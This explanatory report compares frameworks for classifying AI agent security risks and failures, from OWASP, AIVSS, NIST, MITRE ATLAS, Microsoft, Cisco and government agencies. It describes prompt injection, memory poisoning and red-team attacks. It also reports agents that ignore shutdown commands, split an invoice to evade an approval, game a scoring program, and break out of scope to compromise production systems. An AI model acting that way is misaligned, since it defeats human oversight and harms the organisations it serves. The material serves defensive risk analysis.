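**ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication**, arises when agents accept forged or altered messages from one another. For example, a rogue server might pose as a trusted agent and ask the others for data. Agents can guard against this by checking a cryptographic signature on each message, but a signature only proves who sent the message, so it does not help if an attacker has taken over the real sender.

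**ASI08, Cascading Failures**, covers errors that spread through connected systems. In OWASP's example, a warehouse agent falsely reports low stock of a component. A planning agent acts on the report and orders other warehouses to send their supplies, which creates real shortages elsewhere. The main safeguards are independent checks between agents and automatic cut-offs. In this case, the planning agent could compare the report with delivery records and stop if they do not match.

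**ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation**, happens when an agent's convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful. The invoice agent might tell the accounts department that a supplier has confirmed its new bank details, when the only confirmation is the thief's email. The employee should see the original evidence as well as the agent's summary. Human approval is also a safeguard against several of the other risks, so this entry matters more than its ninth place suggests.

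**ASI10, Rogue Agents**, covers agents that pursue their own course and may conceal it. The launch post cites an incident at Replit, a company that makes a coding agent. OWASP also describes a trading agent that keeps making risky trades and ignores shutdown commands, so staff have to disconnect it from the network by hand. The main safeguards are monitoring and a shutdown mechanism outside the agent's control.

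Sotiropoulos and colleagues name no specific incident for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09 in their post, although they write, "These are not theoretical risks." For ASI03, they mention leaked credentials but not whose they were. All four risks are plausible, and credential theft is common in ordinary computing, but the post contains less evidence for these risks than for the others.

### How the lists overlap

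The two top-ten lists overlap. Goal hijacking often results from prompt injection, and tool misuse is more likely when an agent has excessive agency. Both lists have an entry for the supply chain. The LLM list refers readers to the agentic list for excessive agency and unbounded consumption in particular, and its appendix links its entries to nine other frameworks.

OWASP has another list of ten agent risks, which it uses for AIVSS. OWASP says the Agentic Top 10 is largely based on this list, but the entries do not match one to one.

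| Agentic Top 10 entry | Main AIVSS risk | Overlapping AIVSS risks |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Goal and instruction manipulation | Memory and context manipulation; critical systems interaction |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | Tool misuse | Multi-agent exploitation; critical systems interaction |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Access control violation | Identity impersonation; untraceability |
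| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Supply chain and dependency risk | Tool misuse; multi-agent exploitation |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Tool misuse | Access control violation; critical systems interaction |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Memory and context manipulation | Goal and instruction manipulation; cascading failures |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Multi-agent exploitation | Access control violation; identity impersonation |
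| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Cascading failures | Multi-agent exploitation; memory and context manipulation |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Identity impersonation | Goal and instruction manipulation; access control violation |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Access control violation | Untraceability; goal and instruction manipulation |

OWASP matches every entry in the Top 10 to three AIVSS risks, but some of the matches are loose. For example, it puts an agent that persuades an employee to make a bad payment mainly under identity impersonation, even though the agent doesn't have to impersonate anyone. OWASP explains that the Top 10 emphasises attackers' techniques and ways of failing, while AIVSS describes weaknesses in a system. AIVSS therefore treats a rogue agent as the result of several failures, including poor access control and missing logs, rather than as a separate vulnerability.

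No Top 10 entry maps mainly to "untraceability", which means that nobody can reconstruct what an agent did. A company that builds its risk register from the Top 10 alone could therefore overlook logs, which its auditors will ask for.

OWASP's longer catalogue, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, is useful for finding such gaps. Its first version, published in February 2025 before the Top 10, listed 15 threats. Two of them, "repudiation and untraceability" and "resource overload", have no entry of their own in the Top 10. OWASP released version 1.1 of the catalogue with the Top 10 to align the two. The Top 10 is easier to teach and to present to a board, but someone designing an agent should work from the catalogue.

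### Scoring a risk with AIVSS

AIVSS is meant to score how serious a weakness is in a company's own agent, from 0 to 10, which neither top-ten list can do. OWASP expands the abbreviation in at least three ways, all of which describe vulnerability scoring for AI. Huang (2026) announced the current version, 0.8, on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

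AIVSS starts with a score from version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual method for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. It adds an "uplift" for the agent's own characteristics, on the theory that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can act. An assessor rates ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full).

In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a low CVSS score of 2.1.

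| Factor | What the assessor rates | Rating in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | The range and power of the agent's tools | 0 |
| Language | Plain-language instructions that drive its actions | 1 |
| Context | Use of information about its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Different actions from the same input | 1 |
| Opacity | Difficulty of tracing why it acted | 1 |
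| Persistence | Memory between sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Ability to switch roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Dependence on other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Ability to change its own instructions, tools or code | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6.5** |

The formula also includes a threat multiplier, which is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The last input is a mitigation factor, which is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

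Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

In the example, the uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 4.98. With no effective safeguards, the final score is (2.1 + 4.98) × 1, which rounds to 7.1. The "high" band starts at 7.0, so the minor flaw now counts as a serious one. OWASP concludes that when most of a score comes from the uplift, a company should restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory, before working on the original flaw. This is probably the most useful part of AIVSS, because an ordinary CVSS score would have put the problem near the bottom of the list.

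Two careful assessors could easily disagree about the assistant's score. OWASP gives it a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goal. But under OWASP's scoring guide, an agent that can change only its prompts or settings gets half a point, and a full point requires the ability to alter tools or run code. With half a point, the score falls to 6.7 and the risk drops from "high" to "medium".

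The mitigation factor can change the result even more. If an assessor decides that the safeguards are strong, the score is multiplied by 0.67, so even a 10 drops to 6.7, which rates as "medium". OWASP's example of tool misuse has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9, but strong safeguards would reduce the AIVSS score to 6.6. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, yet the formula can produce a score well below it. OWASP does tell assessors to assume weak safeguards unless they can show otherwise, and it calls the 0.67 provisional.

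The scores are also of little use for ranking the ten risks. All of OWASP's worked examples score "high" or "critical" without safeguards. Goal manipulation has the lowest score, although contributors to a December 2025 survey placed it among the three most severe risks. That score applies to one mild scenario, while the contributors were judging the whole category. A company should therefore score its own agent rather than copy the published numbers into its risk register.

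### The Agent Control Standard

A list or a score helps people choose safeguards, but something still has to stop a bad payment while the agent is running. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* addresses this step by describing how agent platforms should provide "hooks" and how safety policies can use them to control the agent. OWASP announced the standard's donation to the GenAI Security Project on 2 September 2026.

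A hook is a point in the agent's loop where other software can intervene. When the invoice agent proposes to change a supplier's account number, a hook could pass the proposal to a policy before the change takes effect. The policy might allow the change only if an employee has recorded a phone call to the supplier. Ordinary software enforces this rule, so persuasive text from the model cannot override it. The policies are also meant to be portable, so the company should be able to keep them if it moves the agent to a different platform.

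The standard does not specify what the rules should be. A policy that blocks single payments above $5,000 would miss the split invoice unless someone had thought of that case and written a rule for it. The risk lists can help people identify such cases in advance.

Some practitioners doubt that more rules will solve the problem. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an agent generates its behaviour afresh each time it runs, so nobody can approve all of it in advance. He prefers systems that detect failures quickly and adapt, and he argues that limiting an agent's freedom also limits its ability to repair its own security gaps. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells identity software, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that permissions can be fixed and predictable even when the model is not.

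How to resolve the disagreement depends partly on the agent. A coding agent that can run any command can take too many actions for anyone to write a rule for each, so fast detection matters a great deal. The invoice agent has only a few tools, and a company can write sensible rules for all of them. Detection would also come too late for some of the invoice agent's mistakes, since the company may not get its money back once a payment has reached a thief.

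## Attack and failure catalogues from NIST, MITRE, Microsoft and Cisco

Security teams that want fuller coverage than OWASP's top-ten lists, or reference codes for their reports, can use a longer catalogue. NIST and MITRE each publish a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Microsoft has one of the ways agents fail, and Cisco has one that began with attackers' objectives. Six government agencies have added a simpler scheme with five categories of risk.

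Before choosing one of the five schemes, a company should check whether it covers failures that involve no attacker. All five have a category for a thief tricking the invoice agent into changing a supplier's bank details, but some have none for the agent changing them because it misread a genuine number.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out NIST's taxonomy, which has the reference number AI 100-2. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. In a well-known example, changes to an image make a vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The taxonomy has five dimensions:

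- the type of AI system, either predictive (it classifies or forecasts) or generative (it produces text, images or other content)
- the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, such as training or deployment
- the attacker's goal, meaning the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate
- the attacker's capabilities and access
- the attacker's knowledge of how the system learns and works

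The invoice fraud targets a generative system after deployment, and its goal is to violate the integrity of the payment process. The thief can put text where the model will read it and needs to know almost nothing about how the model works.

An index groups the attacks and gives each one a code that starts with "NISTAML". The groups for generative AI are availability (01), integrity (02), privacy (03), misuse (04) and supply chain (05). Supply chain is a route into a system rather than an attacker's goal, so the scheme mixes two kinds of category.

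NIST gives indirect prompt injection the same code, NISTAML.015, whether the attacker wants to disrupt a service, corrupt its output or steal data, so a risk register that lists only the code leaves out the attacker's goal. Model poisoning has separate codes under availability (.011), integrity (.026) and supply chain (.051), and someone who searches for one will miss the others. In June 2025, NIST posted a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, so a company should look for corrections before it copies codes into its own documents.

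The NIST taxonomy's section on agent security is less than a page long, and its index has no entry for misuse of an agent's tools or for false information in its memory. The closest entry is probably "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039), but it is listed under privacy, which isn't the main problem with a changed account number. These gaps are partly because NIST published the taxonomy in March 2025, before most of the agent lists existed.

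Vassilev and colleagues also leave out flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. That is reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks, but it leaves no code for the split $8,000 invoice or for a $4,500 payment on a $1,500 bill.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE modelled its ATLAS catalogue on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Both describe attacks in terms of tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or avoiding detection, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS also contains mitigations, which it links to the techniques they counter, and case studies that show how techniques are combined in an attack.

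CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes one such case from 2020. Microsoft's red team (a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses) targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The testers sent the model enough queries to build a working copy. They searched the copy for inputs it handled badly, then used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. ATT&CK doesn't describe this well because nobody broke into a computer. ATLAS therefore adds two tactics to the 14 it takes from ATT&CK: "AI Model Access" for the attacker's level of access to the model, and "AI Attack Staging" for preparations such as building the copy.

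The invoice fraud can also be described as a sequence of steps. Finding out which suppliers the company uses would be reconnaissance. The hidden instructions in the email are a technique called LLM Prompt Injection, and the false account number in long-term memory gives the thief persistence, meaning a lasting foothold. The stolen payments are the impact. Like Howard and Longstaff's chain of steps, this sequence helps a security team see where a control could interrupt the attack.

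ATLAS has grown quickly. The September 2025 figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The 2026 figures come from the data file MITRE (2026) released in May and from counts by CyberDefenders and in EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), published in August.

| Contents of ATLAS | September 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Techniques and sub-techniques together | 112 | About 170 |
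| Mitigations | 26 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |

EC-Council, which runs security certifications, says ATLAS has 170 techniques, while MITRE's file says 101. The difference is whether sub-techniques count. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now issues monthly releases, so anyone who quotes a total should give the version too. (CTID is a MITRE research centre whose members include banks and security companies.)

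Many of the additions concern agents. In autumn 2025, MITRE added "AI Agent Context Poisoning", with separate entries for an agent's memory and for a single conversation thread. Another new technique, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", covers attackers who use the agent's own tools to send data out. For example, an attacker could make the invoice agent email its supplier list to a stranger. Other entries cover finding out which tools an agent has or what triggers it to act, and changing its settings.

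The same update gave each technique a maturity label. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. A company with limited time can start with the realized techniques. The label also helps readers tell real attacks from exercises. The 2020 case was an exercise, and EC-Council says the case studies include red-team demonstrations as well as incidents, so CyberDefenders' description of the case studies as "real attacks on real systems" is too broad.

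ATLAS can also show which steps different attacks have in common. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A control at a chokepoint should be efficient because it can stop several attacks that otherwise look different.

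All of this assumes an adversary. ATLAS has no tactic for an agent that splits an invoice to pay a supplier on time.

### Microsoft's failure modes

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of agent failures that covers them whether or not an attacker caused them. The team started with failures it had found in Microsoft's own agents, had other groups in the company check the list, and then interviewed outside practitioners.

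It divided the failures into security and safety. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure harms users or society, as when a system gives some users worse service than others without being told to. The invoice agent could have a safety failure if it always paid large suppliers before small ones, even if every payment was correct. The team also separated failures that only agents have, such as those in messages between agents, from older problems that matter more in agents, such as hallucination (plausible but false output).

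The taxonomy came with a case study in which an attacker corrupts an agent's memory and uses it to steal data. One recommended safeguard is to require outside authentication or validation before the agent updates its memory.

Version 2.0 followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* calls the first version "largely forward-looking" and gives four reasons for revising it:

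- **Open-source agents spread quickly.** OpenClaw launched in January 2026, and an audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities. Within a week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking passwords or access keys.
- **MCP became the usual way to connect models to tools.** Researchers and vendors published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025.
- **Companies began using agents that operate a computer through its screen.** These agents can fall for tricks that previously worked only on people.
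- **The red team had a year of evidence.** Its tests of deployed agents confirmed some predictions and falsified others, though the announcement doesn't identify the ones that failed.

The revision added seven categories.

| New category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plug-in, tool or prompt template from outside carries plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
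| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent overstates its identity or permissions, and the coordinating agent does not check |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for the agent |
| Session context contamination | An attacker plants information early in a long session that skews later decisions |
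| MCP / plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools |
| Capability / architecture disclosure | The agent reveals details such as its tools, instructions or approval rules |

Some of these additions overlap. Malicious instructions in an outside tool's description, for example, fit both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse. Nearly all the additions are about attackers, so they do little for a company worried about honest mistakes.

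The red team got past human approval more often than any other safeguard. In several tests, an outside input led to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human involvement after someone started the agent. A company that relies on an employee to approve large payments should therefore test that step as it would test software. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse. It also recommends that approval requests describe the underlying tool calls instead of repeating the agent's account of them.

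Indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-domain prompt injection, was the most reliable entry point. Testers often combined it with memory poisoning, because a single successful injection could plant instructions that the agent would retrieve in later sessions. Agents also often revealed their tools or internal rules when simply asked, and many of the most damaging attacks depended on that information.

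These results support the experts who ranked prompt injection first on OWASP's list despite few recorded incidents, because a red team's success doesn't depend on victims reporting attacks. They don't settle why so few incidents are recorded, since the success of skilled testers is weak evidence of how often criminals try. Microsoft also gives frequencies only in words, such as "high" and "very high", without the number of tests or the success rate. A company can use the findings to decide what to test, but not to estimate its chance of an attack.

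### Cisco's framework

Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes the second version of the company's framework, released in 2026, nine months after the first. The framework divides each objective into techniques and subtechniques. The new version's two changes are both relevant to whether different people would classify an incident the same way.

The first change merges prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules) into one objective, "Goal Hijacking". Cisco says that if five researchers sorted the hardest attacks into those two groups, their answers would probably differ. This example is hypothetical, but it is consistent with the low agreement that other researchers found for overlapping categories. The taxonomy still makes the distinctions that affect defence, such as where the input came from, at the level of techniques.

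The other change is a new objective called "Agentic Autonomy Failures", for agents that go wrong without an identifiable instruction from outside. It has eight subtechniques under three techniques:

- **Excessive Agency:** the agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval or using a tool that the task doesn't call for.
- **Goal Drift:** the agent adds unauthorised work, swaps its goal for another or gradually abandons its limits.
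- **Reward Hacking:** the agent pursues the appearance of success, for example by gaming a metric or working around a check.

Cisco's taxonomy finally covers the split invoice. It is excessive agency, because the agent skipped an approval it should have waited for, and arguably also reward hacking, because the agent worked around a check. Cisco applies both labels to an incident OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which agents running with reduced safeguards coordinated through an unauthorised message board and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Reviewers found that many of the agents recognised that this was out of scope but kept looking for ways to influence the program that scored them.

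Cisco uses "excessive agency" to describe something an agent does, while OWASP uses it to describe a design flaw. An agent that has far too many permissions but has never misused them therefore has excessive agency by OWASP's definition but not by Cisco's.

The boundary between hijacking and drift also depends on what investigators can find. Cisco counts an event as hijacking if a user, an attacker or a poisoned document introduced the new goal, and as drift if there is no identifiable instruction. A company with poor logs might therefore mistake an attack for drift and choose the wrong controls.

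To make such decisions more consistent, Cisco has written a detailed specification, called a constitution, for each category. Each one covers hard cases and gives examples of what does and doesn't belong in the category. Cisco doubts that a person can keep all this in mind, so it has a language model apply the full text to each case. Under one rule, if someone undoes the damage completely, the label for the outcome may be removed, but the record of the unauthorised action stays. If the company recovered both halves of the split payment, it would still have to log that the agent bypassed its spending limit.

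Cisco also reused the code "OB-002", which meant jailbreaks in the first version and means autonomy failures in the second. An old report and a new one can therefore use the same label for almost opposite problems.

### The six agencies' five categories

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on agents on 1 May. Its five categories are broader than those in the other catalogues and have no codes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners illustrate each one with a scenario:

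- **Privilege risks** arise when an agent has too much access, or when someone steals or fakes its identity. The scenario is the procurement agent whose broad access an attacker inherits.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from insecure choices before the agent starts work. A customer support agent checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker compromises its scheduling add-on, the old approvals still hold, and the attacker goes on to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.
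- **Behaviour risks** cover agents that act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable, as when the update agent deletes the firewall logs.
- **Structural risks** come from the connections among agents, tools and the outside world. In the scenario, a small coordination flaw overloads a group of agents. They start to accept each other's false outputs, and one of them selects a malicious tool.
- **Accountability risks** arise when nobody can work out why something happened. Several agents approve a payment together, it turns out to be wrong, and the scattered logs do not show which agent caused the error.

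The last category is the most distinctive, because it gives untraceable actions, which OWASP's Agentic Top 10 leaves out, a fifth of the scheme.

The categories overlap. The procurement scenario illustrates privilege risks, but the attacker gets in through a compromised tool, which is a structural risk. Prompt injection appears under behaviour risks, but the guidance also discusses it as a weakness that agents inherit from language models. The term "rogue agents" can also mislead, because the agencies use it mainly for agents that an attacker has compromised, while OWASP uses it for agents that deviate from their intended behaviour on their own.

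The larger difficulty for someone choosing controls is that the agencies sort risks into five kinds but group their recommendations under designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. This suits a reader who wants to know what to do at each stage, but a security team that has identified a structural risk must search all four parts for safeguards.

The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that stores bank details and pays up to $5,000 without approval is probably doing more than that, however carefully the company classifies its risks.

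### The same incident in five schemes

The schemes agree fairly well on the case where hidden instructions in an email make the invoice agent change a supplier's bank details. Each has an entry that covers instructions from outside, although Cisco's and the agencies' are much broader than NIST's. ATLAS and Microsoft also have entries for the false number in the agent's memory.

The sources no longer agree if the supplier's email was genuine and the agent copied the account number wrongly. NIST and MITRE have no entry for this error because nobody attacked. Cisco's new objective doesn't cover it either, since the agent stayed within its authority, kept its goal and didn't game anything. The agencies cover such mistakes under accountability, where few people would think to look. A company that files its incidents by ATLAS technique alone would have to leave this one out or wrongly record it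 as an attack.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Hidden instructions changed the bank details | The agent miscopied a genuine account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues | Attacks, by system, stage, goal, capability and knowledge | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), under integrity | No entry; outside its scope |
| ATLAS, by MITRE | Attackers' tactics and techniques | LLM Prompt Injection, then AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | No entry; assumes an attacker |
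| Failure modes, by Microsoft | Safety and security failures of agents | Cross-domain prompt injection, then memory poisoning | Hallucination is the closest |
| Version 2 of the framework, by Cisco | Attackers' objectives and failures of autonomy | Goal Hijacking (OB-001) | None of the three autonomy failures fits |
| Joint guidance, by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Broad sources of risk | Behaviour risks, and privilege risks for the excess access | Accountability risks, under accuracy |

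## Why no single taxonomy has been agreed

Some of these schemes have a category for an invoice agent that miscopies an account number, and others don't. No one is responsible for reconciling them, and people disagree about whether anyone should be. Much of the evidence comes from responses to NIST's January 2026 request for comments on agent security. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported more than 930 responses. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, counted just over 80 substantive ones. Most of those were about safeguards rather than names for risks, but they show fairly well where people disagree.

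### Risks with and without an attacker

NIST's request covered security problems caused by models that nobody has compromised. But in its Federal Register notice (2026), NIST recommended that respondents use the AI 100-2 taxonomy, which covers only attacks.

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, argued that this gap appears throughout NIST's publications, which cover outsiders who attack a system and people who deliberately misuse one, but not an agent that does harm while working normally. All seven example incidents in SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response, begin with the words "an attacker". In April 2024, a draft of NIST's guidance on generative AI listed badly specified goals as a risk, but the final version in July left them out.

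Anthropic gave examples of what is missing. An agent without access to email might pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation. An agent barred from the personnel system might work out people's salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. Both agents pursue the user's goal within their permissions, but in a way the user never meant to authorise.

Anthropic said such cases don't fit the US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which concerns harm to information or systems "without lawful authority". But the definition also includes violations of security policies and acceptable use policies, so a company with a written rule against inferring salaries could probably call the second example an incident. The split $8,000 invoice broke a spending rule, which many companies would not consider a security policy, so Anthropic's point still holds for some cases.

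In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA partly filled the gap by defining a "control incident", a category for serious uninstructed actions. The category excludes actions caused by prompt injection and those of a model that someone has deliberately backdoored (trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger). The agencies also define a near-miss as a case where a control incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but didn't happen.

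The new definition also has hard cases. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to delete everything from last month and everything from a particular sender. The user wants to delete only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. Two investigators could disagree about whether the deletion was "uninstructed", because the user told the agent to delete emails and the agent's reading is arguably more literal.

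Other organisations divide the risks differently, sometimes using almost the same terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a nonprofit that AI developers support, calls one of its four main concerns "rogue action" and names prompt injection as a core driver of it. OWASP's Rogue Agents entry covers agents that pursue their own course, while a separate entry covers attackers who redirect agents.

| Term | Hidden instructions make the agent change bank details | The agent splits an invoice to avoid an approval |
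|---|---|---|
| Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) | No, because an adversary instructed it | Yes, if the action is significant |
| Rogue action (Frontier Model Forum) | Yes | Yes, as a policy violation |
| Rogue Agents (OWASP) | Better under Agent Goal Hijack | Arguably |
| Rogue agents (Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners) | Yes, since they mainly mean compromised agents | Probably not |

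This disagreement would be fairly easy to settle in theory. A shared taxonomy could include both kinds of event and record whether the operator, an adversary or nobody instructed the action. It would also need an "unknown" option. Anthropic points out that an agent can save its own mistaken inference to its memory, and that an attacker can plant a false one there the same way. In both cases the agent later trusts the information and acts on it, and by then the original source may no longer be available.

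Practitioners also disagree about what "agent" means. Tang and Saadé note that some use the word for systems that follow a fixed sequence of steps, while others reserve it for systems in which the model chooses the steps. If the invoice software always reads, matches and pays in the same order, it has little opportunity to add unauthorised work or change its goal, so a category such as Cisco's "goal drift" would hardly apply to it. Anthropic considers the lack of an agreed definition partly "a healthy sign", because developers are still trying out very different designs.

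### Different users need different lists

NIST asked which threats are specific to agents, and respondents divided up the problem in quite different ways. The table includes answers from BSA, a trade group for software companies; TechNet (2026), a trade group for technology companies generally; and CubeCommons, a much smaller commenter.

| Respondent | How it divided the problem |
|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Four concerns: rogue action, disclosure of sensitive data, integrity attacks, unsafe configuration |
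| BSA | Four characteristics of agents: autonomous action, switching between tools, retained information, unpredictable behaviour |
| TechNet | Six risks: outputs that become actions, prompt injection, tool misuse, compromised tools, harmful sequences of harmless steps, poor records |
| CubeCommons | 47 "vectors" |

Some of these differences arise because each group needs different information. ICBA's *Guidance on AI agent systems must reflect the realities of community banking* (2026) explains that small US banks want to know which agent is acting, what it is allowed to do and who approved that. An auditor would want much the same information. A developer trying to fix the invoice agent needs more technical detail, such as whether the false account number came from an email or from memory. An insurer may need to know only the likely loss.

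A single taxonomy can still offer different levels of detail, with a few broad categories for a board and many narrow ones beneath them for engineers, as ATLAS does with its tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. Lists that classify different things are harder to reconcile, because adding detail doesn't change what they classify. BSA's entries, such as "retained information", are characteristics that make agents hard to secure, while the Frontier Model Forum's are a mixture of causes, events and harms.

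Some respondents doubted that a list of weaknesses is the right place to start. *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026), written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, calls for designers to begin with outcomes they could never accept, "rather than cataloguing vulnerabilities and patching them one by one". It recommends a method from Idaho National Laboratory, in which engineers identify the worst outcomes, trace the paths to them and redesign the system to close those paths.

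For the invoice agent, the worst outcome might be the loss of the company's entire bank balance. The company could have the agent pay from a separate account that holds little money. This would limit the loss whether the cause was a thief, a misread invoice or a badly worded goal, so nobody would need to agree on what to call the cause. But the method is less useful for frequent, smaller losses, and Siskind and colleagues accept that it also needs monitoring and human oversight for risks that nobody can define in advance. They also ask for a larger ATLAS, so they evidently see a use for catalogues.

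### How quickly the lists change

Lists that change every few months are hard to merge. The dates below show how little time passed between versions in 2025 and 2026.

| List | Versions compared | Interval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | September 2025 and May 2026 | 8 months | Techniques rose from 66 to 101 |
| Cisco's framework | First and second | 9 months | Merged two kinds of attack and added failures of autonomy |
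| OWASP's *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* | February and December 2025 | 10 months | Aligned with the new Agentic Top 10 |
| Microsoft's failure modes | April 2025 and June 2026 | 14 months | Added seven categories |
| OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications | November 2024 and August 2026 | About 20 months | Eight of ten entries changed place |

The technology was also changing quickly. Anthropic released MCP in late 2024, and by 2026 both Microsoft and OWASP had defined risks around it. A taxonomy of agent risks agreed in 2024 would have needed revision almost immediately.

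TechNet also warned NIST that rigid mandates could lock in today's security methods before anyone has worked out which ones are best, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That worry is reasonable for compulsory safeguards, but it applies less to names for risks, because a company can adopt a new safeguard before anyone has named the risk it addresses.

The speed of technological change also can't be the whole explanation, because people can share a list that grows. When MITRE adds a technique to ATLAS, companies can keep their records of older ones. Problems arise when a publisher gives an old code a new meaning, as OWASP did with "LLM06" and Cisco did with "OB-002". Publishers could avoid this by retiring old codes instead of reusing them, even if the technology keeps changing at the same rate.

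### What respondents asked NIST to do

TrustMyBot, another small commenter, made the clearest call for a single taxonomy. It wrote that "there is currently no standard classification system for agent misbehavior" and complained that every platform, protocol and certification body defines its own incident categories and severity scales.

Anthropic asked NIST for something looser, a set of terms that would let developers, deployers and researchers describe failures precisely enough to compare them. It wrote, "The goal is not a bright-line test but shared vocabulary." Whether an action counts as a failure often depends on what the user meant and what happened next, which no definition can specify in advance.

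The large trade groups mostly wanted NIST to do less. The bank associations asked for a "concise set of voluntary, consensus-based outputs", according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026). CCIA's *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) argued that AI is a family of different technologies and that rules written for one can do harm when applied to another. CCIA wanted the government to define the safety outcomes it requires and leave the methods to industry.

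These positions are less opposed than they look, because the trade groups were objecting to mandates, and a common set of names would not require anyone to build an agent in a particular way. TechNet itself asked NIST to reduce fragmentation, though by building on existing industry frameworks such as Google's Secure AI Framework and the principles of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group.

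Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. BSA (2026) likewise wanted to modernise traditional defences without replacing them. NIST's own review, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters saw a role for government in offering practical guidance, helping organisations share information and promoting standards. A shared taxonomy could support all three, but few commenters seem to have made it their main request.

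### Mandates and commercial interests

No organisation has the authority to impose a taxonomy on everyone who deploys agents. NIST is not a regulator, and NIST (2026) said the responses would inform "voluntary guidelines". US law requires federal agencies to follow NIST's minimum controls, but it does not require them to use NIST's names for agent risks. OWASP and MITRE can only persuade people to use their taxonomies.

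A NIST standard can become hard to avoid even if it is voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use it as a benchmark for reasonable care, and procurement officials and insurers to adopt it. They also argue that "the firm whose design won the standard gains a durable advantage", because competitors have to build around it.

They were writing about technical standards for identifying agents, where several companies are promoting their own designs. Extending the argument to taxonomies is an inference, and the advantage would probably be smaller because a competitor can adopt another company's risk names in a document without rebuilding its product. However, a vendor that writes the list can give prominence to the risks its product addresses.

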